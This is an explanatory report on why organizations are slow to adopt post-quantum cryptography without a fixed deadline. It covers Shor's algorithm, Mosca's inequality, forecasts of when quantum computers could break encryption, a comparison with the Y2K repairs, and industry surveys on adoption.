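# Why organizations are slow to adopt post-quantum cryptography without a fixed deadline

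## How a quantum computer would break today's encryption, and why nobody can date it

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) is a set of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. It is meant to replace public-key cryptography, the older methods that most organizations use to protect their data and software. A sufficiently large quantum computer, known as a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), would break those older methods. So far as anyone knows, none exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first replacement algorithms in August 2024, and most organizations have barely begun to install them. In the 1990s, by contrast, companies and governments repaired their computers for the year 2000 by a date that nobody could move. The quantum threat has no such date, which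 may explain the delay. Whether it does depends partly on what exactly would break, how long the replacement takes and how much warning anyone could expect.

### What public-key cryptography does

In symmetric encryption, the older and simpler kind, the sender and receiver use the same secret key to lock and unlock messages. Two parties who have never met must first agree on that key over a line that strangers can read. Public-key cryptography solves this problem by giving each party a pair of matching keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Nobody with a conventional computer can work out the private key from the public one in any useful time.

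The key pair has two uses. One is key establishment, in which two parties, such as a browser and a bank, agree on a shared secret key. A symmetric cipher then uses that key to encrypt everything else they send. The other is the digital signature. The owner of the private key signs a document or program with it, and anyone can use the public key to check who signed it and whether it has changed at all since. *Are Enterprises Ready for Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity?* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists web traffic, private company networks, digital signatures and secure e-mail among the things that depend on one use or the other.

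The two common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on calculations that are easy in one direction only. In RSA, the owner multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product. For RSA-2048, the usual size, the product has up to 617 digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). Multiplying the primes takes an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on a conventional computer. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the owner adds a starting point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes the resulting point. An attacker has to work out the secret number.

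### Why Shor's algorithm breaks it

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His method goes through repetition. To factor a number N, pick a smaller number g and write down the remainders that g, g², g³ and so on leave when divided by N. The list always ends up repeating, provided g and N share no factor. With N = 15 and g = 7 the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the period is 4. Now raise g to half the period: 7² = 49. Its neighbours, 48 and 50, each share a factor with 15, namely 3 and 5, and those are the primes. (Some choices of g fail, for instance when the period is odd, and one tries another.)

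A laptop can do every step except finding the period. For a 617-digit N, the period may have hundreds of digits, and no conventional computer could go through the list until it repeats. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a blend of many values at once. It loads a blend of all the exponents and computes the remainder for the whole blend. Measuring one remainder leaves only the exponents that produce it, which are spaced exactly one period apart. Another operation, the quantum Fourier transform, turns that spacing into a number the machine can read out.

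The regular spacing matters because a quantum computer cannot simply try every key and report the right one. Reading a blend yields one random value from it. Symmetric ciphers have no comparable pattern, and they remain largely secure. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) do not expect to replace them in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, NIST's draft transition plan. Elliptic curves do have such a pattern, which a second version of Shor's algorithm uses to find the secret number. Elliptic-curve keys are also much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer would be enough to break them.

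### Why old messages are at risk now and signatures are not

An eavesdropper who records an encrypted session today captures both the opening exchange that established the key and the content encrypted with it. The symmetric cipher protecting the content would withstand a future CRQC, but the opening exchange would not, and breaking it reveals the key to the content. Copying encrypted data now to read it once a CRQC exists is called "harvest now, decrypt later", and upgrading the encryption afterward doesn't protect data already copied. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told congressional staff in November 2026 that policymakers tend to pay for security after an incident, and "if we do that in this case, we lose," according to MeriTalk, a news site on federal technology.

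Attackers gain nothing by stockpiling signatures. A forgery is useful only while somebody still trusts the key behind it, and nobody can forge one this way before a CRQC exists. An organization that replaces its signatures even a day before then loses nothing, but one that replaces them later could suffer worse damage than leaked files. An attacker could derive a server's private key from its public key, forge certificates and impersonate a privileged user, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*. At the November briefing, Eugenia Lostri, a security policy analyst at Google, gave the example of malicious software that looks like a legitimate update.

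Some devices are an exception because the code that checks signatures cannot be changed after they leave the factory. According to MeriTalk's October 2026 summary, NIST advises building quantum-resistant checking into these devices from the start if they will stay in service for many years. A pump controller with a working life of twenty years would therefore need it by the day it is manufactured.

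### The replacements, and the work of installing them

NIST issued three standards in August 2024. FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, which lets two parties establish a shared secret key over a public channel. FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme. Both are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. FIPS 205 specifies SLH-DSA, a signature scheme built on hash functions. Le and colleagues describe it as a backup in case somebody finds a flaw in the lattice methods.

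The new algorithms run fast, but their keys and signatures are larger. Le and colleagues compare an 800-byte ML-KEM public key with a 32-byte elliptic-curve key, and ML-DSA signatures of a few thousand bytes with 64-byte elliptic-curve ones. The new algorithms are also young. In 2022 researchers using conventional computers broke SIKE, a candidate that had advanced far in NIST's competition. For this reason many engineers favour hybrids, which combine an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker must break both. Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, argues for switching at once without trusting the new encryption alone. Hybrids add cost and complexity, so NIST accepts them as a temporary measure.

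A migration runs roughly as follows.

1. Inventory. The organization finds out where it uses cryptography, with which algorithms and to protect what.
2. Priorities. It ranks its systems, and data that must stay secret for many years goes first.
3. Vendor upgrades. Suppliers build the new algorithms into network protocols, software libraries, security chips and the systems that issue digital certificates. Most organizations write none of this themselves and have to wait for it.
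4. Testing. The organization checks that the upgraded products work with one another. NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, includes tests of this kind with vendors.
5. Replacement. The organization switches the old algorithms off and replaces equipment that cannot run the new ones. Vincent Voci of the network company Cloudflare told the November briefing that some devices on power grids and pipelines cannot take an upgrade at all.

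The migration sequence is hard to shorten. An application cannot move to post-quantum signatures until the certificate systems it relies on have moved, and those systems depend on libraries and hardware that others make.

Moody and colleagues estimate that past changes of algorithm took 10 to 20 years from a finished standard to full integration. NIST kept that estimate in the final version of NIST IR 8547 in October 2026 and wrote that the US government's new deadlines "leave little margin", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). Lostri adds that the earlier transitions were simpler. The estimate covers whole industries, and a well-run company could finish its own part much sooner. Counting from August 2024, when NIST published its first post-quantum standards, 10 to 20 years gives a range of 2034 to 2044.

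### Mosca's inequality

The usual way to turn these quantities into a judgement comes from Michele Mosca, a professor at the University of Waterloo who also runs the security company evolutionQ. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, state it in terms of three periods: the time an organization needs to migrate, the time its data must then stay secret, and the time until a CRQC exists. The organization is safe only if

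migration time + secrecy time < time until a CRQC.

An organization that starts migrating in 2026 and needs five years will send its last file under the old encryption in 2031. If its data must stay secret for ten years, that file has to remain unreadable until 2041. Somebody may copy the file when it is sent and decrypt it later, so the organization is safe only if no CRQC exists before 2041.

Both numbers on the left vary widely between organizations. The table assumes a start in 2026 and shows the earliest acceptable year for a CRQC to exist.

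| Migration takes | No secrecy needed afterwards | 10 years of secrecy | 25 years of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2031 | 2041 | 2056 |
| 10 years | 2036 | 2046 | 2061 |
| 20 years | 2046 | 2056 | 2071 |

The first column fits most signatures. The last might fit medical records or state secrets, but even an instant migration wouldn't protect files that had already been copied. If a file copied in 2026 must stay secret for 25 years, it is safe only if no one builds a CRQC before 2051.

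An organization that fails the inequality exposes more data the later it finishes migrating. Suppose the organization in the example finishes in 2031 and a CRQC appears in 2038. Files it sent before 2028 have passed their ten years and no longer need protection. Files sent from 2028 to 2031 can be decrypted while they still need to be secret, the last of them for three more years. Each further year of delay would have exposed another year's files. Unlike the Year 2000 bug, this problem has no single date on which a late organization finds out that it is late, and if its data was harvested, it may never find out.

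### How wide the forecasts are

The time until a CRQC, the right-hand side of the inequality, is the only quantity in it that an organization can neither measure nor influence. Mosca and Piani have surveyed specialists about it every year since 2019. In the December 2024 edition, 32 experts each gave ranges of likelihood for several periods. Averaging the lower ends gives about a 19 percent chance of a CRQC within ten years, and averaging the upper ends gives about 34 percent. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, dated March 2026, drew on answers from 26 experts and raised the ten-year range to 28–49 percent, with 51–70 percent for fifteen years. Individual answers vary more than those averages suggest. Half of the 26 put the ten-year chance at about 50 percent or higher, and six put it above 70, according to a news summary, *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*.

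These surveys are the best available, but they have weaknesses. The panels are small and their membership changes, so part of the jump between editions may reflect who answered. Mosca's company works in post-quantum security. The 2024 edition also defined a CRQC as a machine that breaks RSA-2048 within 24 hours, which is stricter than the inequality requires, because a spy who recorded encrypted traffic ten years ago can wait a month to decrypt it.

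The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, gives a vaguer forecast. Its *Quantum Computing* (2026), published that October, reproduces the survey of 32 experts and reports that some experts expect a CRQC within 10 to 20 years, possibly as soon as the 2030s. That forecast was already somewhat dated, because GAO had finished the audit in September 2025, before the newer survey came out. At the early extreme, Niccolo De Masi, the head of IonQ, which sells quantum computers, expects a CRQC by the end of the current US administration in January 2029, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How to Prepare Your Organization for Q-Day* (2026).

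GAO attributes the disagreement to uncertainty about how fast the number of qubits will grow and how many a CRQC will need. Current hardware is still far from having enough qubits. IBM presented a 120-qubit chip in late 2025, according to ScienceAlert's *Quantum Computers Could Break Encryption Far Sooner Than We Realized*. But the estimated number needed has been falling.

Physical qubits make errors constantly, so designers spread each reliable "logical" qubit over hundreds or thousands of physical ones, and this overhead makes up most of the machine. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) cut the estimate to under a million while assuming the same hardware. The reduction came entirely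 from theory. He used an approximate form of arithmetic that keeps far fewer values in memory, packed the idle logical qubits into about a third of the space, and shrank the part of the machine that prepares the most resource-intensive operations. His machine would take just under a week instead of eight hours, so it would fail the 24-hour test in the 2024 survey, but it could still decrypt harvested files.

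*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in about 20 minutes. Earlier estimates required nearly twenty times as many qubits. The researchers, most of them at Google, withheld the circuits for fear of misuse but published a mathematical proof that they have them. By June, an independent group had openly published a construction for the central step that needs comparable resources, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

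Other papers estimate far fewer qubits by assuming different machines. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses cat qubits, in which one of the two basic types of error is rare. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) has the lowest count, but elementary operations on atoms are 100 to 1,000 times slower than on superconducting chips. Babbush and colleagues also discuss the Pinnacle design, which needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and think their own larger but simpler machine would probably be easier to build.

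| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes | Same |
| Pinnacle, as Babbush and colleagues describe it | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Ten connections per qubit |
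| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |

Extrapolating that column to zero would be a mistake, because the first two rows are a fair comparison but the last two describe machines that nobody has built at any scale. Low counts on exotic hardware are also not new. A 2021 paper had already estimated that 13,436 qubits could break RSA-2048, given a special quantum memory and 177 days. Gidney sees no way to cut his figure by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware, but he also quotes the cryptographers' saying that attacks always get better.

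Babbush and colleagues argue that waiting to migrate until quantum computers get close to breaking encryption would fail. They say quantum hardware progresses in jumps as engineers clear successive obstacles, and a team that had cleared them all might go from breaking a toy 32-bit key to breaking a real 256-bit one in very little time. They would treat a public demonstration on 32 bits as a sign that the migration may already have failed. They also expect research groups to publish less as they approach a working machine, and think it conceivable that the first evidence of such a machine will be stolen cryptocurrency.

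If the example organization's fifteen years end around 2041, it would finish in the middle of GAO's range, which runs from 2036 to 2046 (10 to 20 years from its report). The newer survey implies a 30 to 49 percent chance that it would finish before a CRQC exists. To finish in time, the organization would have to start fifteen years before the CRQC. That means 2014 on De Masi's forecast, a decade before there was a standard to install. On GAO's range it means anywhere from 2021 to 2031, and the later date would leave several more budget cycles before work had to begin. The arithmetic is sound in each case, but the result depends on the CRQC date the manager assumes.

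Gidney supports NIST's draft plan to discourage the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. He does not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he prefers that security not depend on progress being slow.

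## Y2K, a computer deadline nobody could move

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, began as a way to save money. Computer memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored only the last two digits of a year, recording 1965 as 65. They expected upgrades to eliminate the problem before 2000, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Much of the code was still running in the 1990s, and managers who had ignored programmers' warnings for years now had to find and repair it by a known deadline, January 1, 2000.

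### The fault and how firms repaired it

A pension program might calculate a person's age by subtracting the last two digits of the birth year from those of the current year. For a man born in 1935, it would get 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999 but 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. The program might then stop with an error, or drop the minus sign, treat the 65-year-old as 35 and end his pension. The Senate committee thought a crash was the better outcome because somebody would notice it and call a technician. A program that kept running could corrupt its own records and pass wrong answers to other systems for weeks.

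Some Y2K failures occurred before midnight on 31 December 1999. Budgeting software had to handle dates in 2000 as soon as an organization's 2000 financial year began, often in the autumn of 1999. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, cites surveys in which most firms had already had some failures and had fixed them quickly. Many clock chips inside pumps, traffic signals and other machines measured elapsed time by subtracting one reading from another, and nobody knew how many such chips there were. A chip that was running at midnight might calculate a negative elapsed time, while one that was switched off might carry on normally.

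Repair began with an inventory, and many organizations found that their lists of computer systems were wrong or did not exist. The railway company Union Pacific counted 7,000 programs with 12 million lines of code and estimated that converting them would take 100 people one year. Firms then repaired their "mission-critical" systems, whose failure would stop the main business, and left much of the rest until the last minute or until after the deadline, when faults would be cheaper to find.

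The full repair was to store all four digits of the year, which meant changing the data files as well as the programs that read them. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule for reading them. With a pivot year of 10, for instance, the program reads 00 to 09 as 2000 to 2009 and 10 to 99 as 1910 to 1999, which makes the pensioner 65 again. The rule fails in 2010, which the program would read as 1910, and a pension office with clients born in 1910 cannot set the pivot any later. Systems with different pivots can also read the same two-digit year differently when they exchange data, as the Senate committee noted in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

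Testers then set the clock forward on a copy of the system to see what happened when the year changed. Some experts put testing at up to half of the total cost, Brown and Campbell write, because a repair in one place often broke something elsewhere. Some found that 5 to 10 percent of software was still defective after repair and extensive checking. In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, testimony to Congress on behalf of the audit office GAO, Willemssen (1999) pressed agencies to also test whole chains of connected systems, since a benefit payment might pass through computers belonging to several organizations. Finally, firms made contingency plans, stockpiling supplies, preparing to do the work by hand and keeping staff on call. Japan planned to have 100,000 computer technicians on call on New Year's Eve.

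### Who was ready, and when

The best record of progress covers the US federal government, because the White House budget office made agencies report every quarter from May 1997. Agencies rated about a fifth of their mission-critical systems as ready in mid-1997, 40 percent in May 1998, 61 percent that November and 92 percent at the end of March 1999. The government had wanted all of them ready by then, but eleven agencies missed the target. The government had set that deadline itself, nine months before the one it could not move, so the late agencies still had time to catch up.

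These figures came from the agencies themselves, and independent checks sometimes contradicted them. The Department of Health and Human Services reported that 54 systems run by outside contractors for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, were ready at the end of 1998. Willemssen reported that an independent reviewer found such serious problems that GAO counted none of them as ready. GAO did, however, judge the progress reports of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to be reliable.

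For private companies there were only surveys. The Senate committee reported the first two in the table, and Brown and Campbell the others.

| Surveyed by | Published | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Federation of Independent Business | May 1998 | US small businesses | One-fifth taking action |
| Gartner, a consultancy | October 1998 | All sizes, worldwide | Almost a quarter had not started |
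| International Data Corporation (IDC), a research firm | 1999 | 1,145 in North America | Over 85 percent expected to finish by the third quarter |
| Forrester, a consultancy | 1999 | Major global firms | 89 percent through initial repairs, 84 percent through final testing |
| National Association of Manufacturers | July 1999 | US manufacturers | 80 percent had finished |

The rows fit the federal record of slow starts and a rush in the last eighteen months, though they cover different populations and don't track one group over time. Banks, insurers and investment firms led throughout. Health care, education, farming, food processing and construction trailed in Gartner's 1998 ranking, and health care and education were still among the least prepared a year later. The oil industry also trailed in 1998, but by November 1999 Brown and Campbell counted energy among the best-prepared sectors.

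Regulators questioned the leaders in finance early. In 1997 two senators, Robert Bennett and Alfonse D'Amato, wrote to the six federal agencies that supervise financial institutions, and the answers worried them enough to hold hearings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, reminded public companies that the laws against misleading investors covered their Y2K disclosures. It also took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness, according to the Senate committee. Other companies were afraid to say anything in case a customer sued. In one survey, 22 percent said they were in better shape than their lawyers would let them admit. Congress responded in October 1998 with an act that limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about Y2K.

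### What the repairs cost

Brown and Campbell estimated US spending from 1995 to 2001 at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. They were confident that it would exceed $50 billion and thought it unlikely to pass $150 billion. They based their figure on the first two estimates below. The Senate committee quoted the others after the event.

| Estimate | Covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
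| Federal Reserve analysts | US, 1998–2000 | $65 billion | Companies' filings with the SEC, plus government spending |
| IDC, for the Commerce Department | US, 1995–2001 | $114 billion | Surveys of 1,145 companies and 1,043 small businesses |
| IDC, Project Magellan | US | $134 billion | Not given by the committee |
| Gartner | US | $150–225 billion | Not given by the committee |
| IDC, Project Magellan | World | $320 billion | Not given by the committee |
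| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion | Not given by the committee |

The Federal Reserve analysts thought their own figure was probably low, and the $114 billion leaves out legal fees and chips in equipment other than computers. The estimates vary in large part because Y2K expenses are hard to define. If a company replaced an old payroll system in 1998 that it would have replaced in 2001 anyway, one accountant might count the full price as a Y2K expense and another might count none of it. Many organizations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code. The most reliable figure is the federal government's own spending, about $8.5 billion, because agencies reported it to the budget office.

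### What the fixed date did

Every organization faced the same Y2K deadline, so when a bank asked its telephone company whether it would be ready, and the telephone company asked its power supplier, they all meant the same day. These industries did check on one another and publish what they found. Trade associations tracked their members' progress, and no company wanted to finish last. The Australian Treasury noted at the time that the timing of Y2K "is known precisely", unlike that of most economic shocks, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

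The date also made failures easy to see and to blame on somebody. If a utility's billing system broke down on 1 January 2000, customers and reporters would know why, and that the utility had been warned. Brown and Campbell compare this with a hypothetical case where firms knew about the fault but the public did not. Each firm would then weigh the cost of repair against its own likely losses and give little thought to the harm it might do to others. They conclude that publicity led large companies, and small ones on which others depended, to spend more than they otherwise would have. The Senate committee credits the hundreds of letters it wrote to companies and agencies with helping to move the problem from technical staff to top management.

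The deadline also made progress measurable. A manager whose organization was 61 percent ready with thirteen months left could judge whether to hire more programmers, which the percentage alone would not have shown. The spending also had a foreseeable end. IDC's annual figures for the United States rise from $4.6 billion in 1995 to a peak of $31.9 billion in 1998, then fall to $28.9 billion in 1999, $5.2 billion in 2000 and $0.6 billion in 2001. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, as its charter required.

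The same figures show that the fixed date did little to make organizations start early. Less than a fifth of the money had been spent by the end of 1996, although the deadline had been fixed for as long as the faulty code had existed. Not everyone finished the work. In the 1998 small-business survey, two-fifths of owners knew about the problem but planned to do nothing about it before 2000, and another fifth had not heard of it or did not understand it. William Dennis, who ran the survey, estimated that about 330,000 of the firms planning to do nothing depended on computers and would lose 85 percent of their sales or output if those computers failed.

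Lack of credit doesn't seem to explain this, because the government's Small Business Administration told the Senate committee that all its loan programmes were open for Y2K work. Most owners did not think the problem was serious, and many could have gone back to paper for a while. The committee worried more about medium-sized firms, which were too automated to work by hand and often lacked the staff or money for repairs.

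### Whether the money was wasted

When the date came, almost nothing went wrong, even in places that had done little to prepare. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) concludes that most of the spending achieved nothing. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had made the same argument in print before the date, favours repairing in advance the few systems that must never stop and fixing the rest when they fail, as firms do with other software faults.

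Quiggin's main example is Italy. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs were limited to critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany around the New Year, yet neither country suffered serious disruption. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available in advance. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, he thought the best forecast for 2000 was also zero critical failures. A weakness in this argument is that many organizations had repaired their critical systems before 1999, so a quiet year could mean either that the danger was small or that the repairs had worked.

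Forecasters overestimated the danger from embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent, according to the Senate committee. The analyst Nick Gogerty forecast $1.1 trillion of damage worldwide, a figure reported in Computerworld's *Global Y2K damages cost US$1.1 trillion*.

Quiggin argues that managers overspent because they risked more blame for doing too little. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit if nothing broke and might face a lawsuit if something did. A manager who overspent could say that the repairs had worked, and Quiggin points out that nobody was sued for spending too much.

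William Daley, the US commerce secretary, defended the spending in November 1999 by saying that doing nothing would have cost far more, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999), but the study his department was publishing gave no estimate of that cost. The Senate committee defended the spending on the grounds that the United States was more computerized than most countries and had more interconnected systems. Quiggin accepts this argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere and, on the official account, older equipment should have caused more trouble.

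The committee also argued that late starters had used American tools and experience. Quiggin replies that Australia could then have waited too. That is sound advice for one country, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to develop the tools first.

Another reply is that the late starters did more than they seemed to. The committee thought observers had underestimated the repairs made in the last two months of 1999 and the influence of multinational companies on the countries where they operated. Some organizations abroad had set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the fault. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people overseas had been "simply embarrassed" and had kept quiet about their failures. He may be right about minor faults, but no country could have hidden a national blackout.

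Brown and Campbell note that the launch of the euro in January 1999 had forced European banks to review and revise their computer systems anyway, which may help to explain what happened in Italy. Italy had also repaired its critical systems to some extent, so its experience is better evidence for Quiggin's advice to fix the essentials than for doing nothing.

Twenty-five years after the date, Quiggin wrote in the short essay *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind. In the comments, a software engineer described faults in laboratory systems that handled medical tests for millions of patients in Queensland. Samples spoil, and a backlog could have harmed people. Quiggin agreed that such systems had needed repair. He was complaining about organizations like the government body on whose board he had sat, which was told to check its microwave ovens even though it published reports and had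 no systems that depended on dates.

The two sides now disagree mainly about how much of the money went to each kind of system, which nobody has measured. Small firms recovered quickly, which supports Quiggin's argument in their case. But their recovery is weak evidence about a bank or a hospital laboratory, where errors could spread for days before anyone traced them.

The dispute matters here because Italy and Australia faced the same deadline and responded very differently. Quiggin attributes the difference partly to how quickly news travelled between English-speaking countries and partly to the fact that companies there could expect to be sued. If he is right, the fixed date produced a large effort only where managers also expected to be blamed for a failure. The date still mattered, however, because it determined when they could be blamed.

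### How the quantum threat differs

In both Y2K and the move to post-quantum cryptography, the weakness sits in old code that few people remember, organizations have poor lists of where it is, and a repair in one system can fail because a partner has not made the matching change. The differences mostly make the quantum problem harder to manage.

A company in 1996 that needed three years for its repairs could count back from 2000 and see that it had to start within a year. Without a firm date for a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), managers cannot do the same calculation, and a colleague who wants to spend the money elsewhere can assume a later date.

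Post-quantum cryptography is also harder to test than Y2K repairs were. In 1998 a programmer could move a clock forward, show the board a payroll system failing, and then show the repaired version passing the same test. No company can run the equivalent test for quantum attacks, because nobody is known to have a quantum computer powerful enough to break current encryption. Engineers can check that the new encryption runs and connects to other products, but the evidence that it resists quantum attack is that mathematicians have not yet found a way to break it.

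Staff also had early warnings of Y2K, because they saw errors in 1999 and corrected them. Organizations get no such warning when attackers harvest their encrypted files.

Fixing on failure also doesn't work for data that must stay secret, because attackers may have already harvested it. Organizations can recover more easily from forged signatures, because they can cancel a compromised key and issue another. But the new key has to use an algorithm that a quantum computer cannot break, and switching to such an algorithm can take years if the organization has not already started. By contrast, the small firms that waited in 2000 could usually correct a wrong date within days.

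## What companies say they have done about post-quantum encryption

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far a company has got with post-quantum cryptography (PQC), because nothing breaks if it has done nothing. Scans of the internet show which websites offer the new encryption, but they miss a company's internal systems, plans and budget. The main evidence on those is what staff tell survey firms, which have run about a dozen surveys on the subject since the start of 2025. In the headline figures, one sponsor reports that 87 percent of organizations are working on the change, and another reports 38 percent. Much of the gap comes from how the sponsors worded their questions and whom they asked.

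### How many have started

The largest survey, by the consultancy PwC, covered 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July 2026. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) reports that 21 percent of organizations were implementing quantum security measures and 49 percent had not begun. The results were almost identical in 2025, when PwC surveyed 3,887 people in the same months. That year, 22 percent were implementing measures and 29 percent were piloting or testing them, according to FM magazine's *Why leaders at many companies are scrambling to outpace cyber risks*, and PwC reported that 49 percent had not considered or started them. On this evidence, companies made no progress between the first summer after NIST published its standards and the second.

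PwC's categories are loose. "Not begun" includes companies that are studying the problem. Among Indian respondents, 31 percent were exploring measures but had not started, and only 1 percent had neither considered nor planned any, according to Voice&Data's *India ahead of global average in quantum-resistant security*. The survey also does not distinguish between quantum-resistant technologies or measure how widely companies use them in live systems, according to the same article. A company that had upgraded a single system could count itself as implementing.

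Other surveys found that a similar share of organizations had not started. In a Gartner survey of chief information security officers (CISOs), 51 percent had not begun any post-quantum activity, according to IT-Online's *Top five actions CISOs should be taking now* (2026). ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 2,600 people in 2025 and reported that 55 percent of enterprises had taken no steps to prepare for quantum computing.

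In the same ISACA poll, 62 percent of respondents worried that quantum computers would break today's internet encryption, but only 5 percent said their organization had a defined strategy. This gap is weaker evidence of inaction than it looks, because ISACA asked about a "quantum computing strategy", which could mean a plan to use quantum computers or to defend against them, and the poll covered both. ISACA also reported that 38 percent of the enterprises that had taken steps were exploring quantum-safe cryptography, or about 17 percent of all enterprises in the poll. Many respondents were in a poor position to know, since 40 percent were unaware of their company's plans and 44 percent had never heard of the NIST standards.

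Keyfactor, which sells software for managing certificates, surveyed cybersecurity leaders in North America and Europe in 2025. ITPro's *Nearly half of enterprises aren't prepared for quantum cybersecurity threats* reports that 42 percent were actively addressing the risk from quantum computing. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran a survey for Entrust, which sells certificates and encryption hardware. In Entrust's *2026 Global State of Post-Quantum and Cryptographic Security Trends*, published in January 2026, 38 percent said their organizations were preparing, down from 41 percent a year earlier. Another 29 percent knew of the possible impact but had not started a strategy, and 31 percent had not considered it.

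The two high figures also come from companies that sell security products. DigiCert, which issues certificates, commissioned Propeller Insights to survey 1,001 IT and security decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Australia in May 2026. In DigiCert's *The Quantum Execution Gap* (2026), 87 percent were "planning, testing, or implementing" post-quantum projects. "Planning" is a loose term, and only 45 percent had developed a transition plan, so at least 42 percent of all respondents were in the 87 percent without having a plan. Axiad (2026), which sells identity-security software, surveyed 315 security and IT leaders at US organizations with 500 or more employees in July 2026. Two-thirds called "harvest now, decrypt later" an active priority, and a third had taken no specific action.

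| Survey | When | Respondents | Had started | Had not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | 2025 | Over 2,600 | Not given | 55 percent, no steps taken |
| Keyfactor | 2025 | Number not given | 42 percent actively addressing the risk | 59 percent, waiting or without plans |
| Entrust | Published January 2026 | 2,925 | 38 percent preparing | 60 percent, aware only or not considered |
| DigiCert | May 2026 | 1,001 | 87 percent planning, testing or implementing | Not given |
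| PwC | May–July 2026 | 3,934 | 21 percent implementing | 49 percent not begun |
| Gartner | 2026 | CISOs, number not given | Not given | 51 percent, no activity |
| Axiad | July 2026 | 315 | 67 percent, steps under way | A third, no specific action |

Five of the seven surveys put the share of companies that had not started adopting post-quantum encryption between 49 and 60 percent, although they asked different people different questions. That range is probably the most dependable result in this material, but it is little help in estimating how many companies have finished.

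The introduction to Entrust's report overstates the sample as 4,149 respondents. The methods section counts 2,925 usable replies, and the figures for the six countries and regions add up to the same total. Ponemon had approached 133,760 people, so about one in 46 were included. People who answer a questionnaire about encryption are presumably more interested in it than those who ignore it, so the true share preparing may be lower than 38 percent. A fall of three points between two such samples may only reflect differences in who replied.

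### What Entrust's 38 percent were doing

About 12 percent of all respondents to Entrust's survey are taking an inventory of their cryptography or making sure they can change it easily. Entrust gives the figure as 32 percent of respondents in its introduction, but the chart behind it covers only the 38 percent who are preparing, and 32 percent of 38 percent is about 12 percent. The stages in the chart add up to 100 percent, so each respondent seems to have picked one. The percentages for the other stages also have to be converted to get shares of the full sample.

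| Stage | Previous survey, share of all | January 2026, share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Building a strategy | 18 percent | 17 percent |
| Taking an inventory or becoming agile | 16 percent | 12 percent |
| Testing in their own systems | 4 percent | 8 percent |
| Preparing, but unsure of the stage | 3 percent | 1 percent |
| All who were preparing | 41 percent | 38 percent |

Entrust treats the fall in the inventory row as a warning that companies lack cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the systems around it. The fall could also be a sign of progress. If respondents could choose only one stage, companies that finished an inventory and went on to testing would move from that row to the next, and the share testing did double. The two surveys did not follow the same companies, so nobody can tell which reading is right. Either way, the 12 percent includes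 only companies working on an inventory at the time, not those that already had one.

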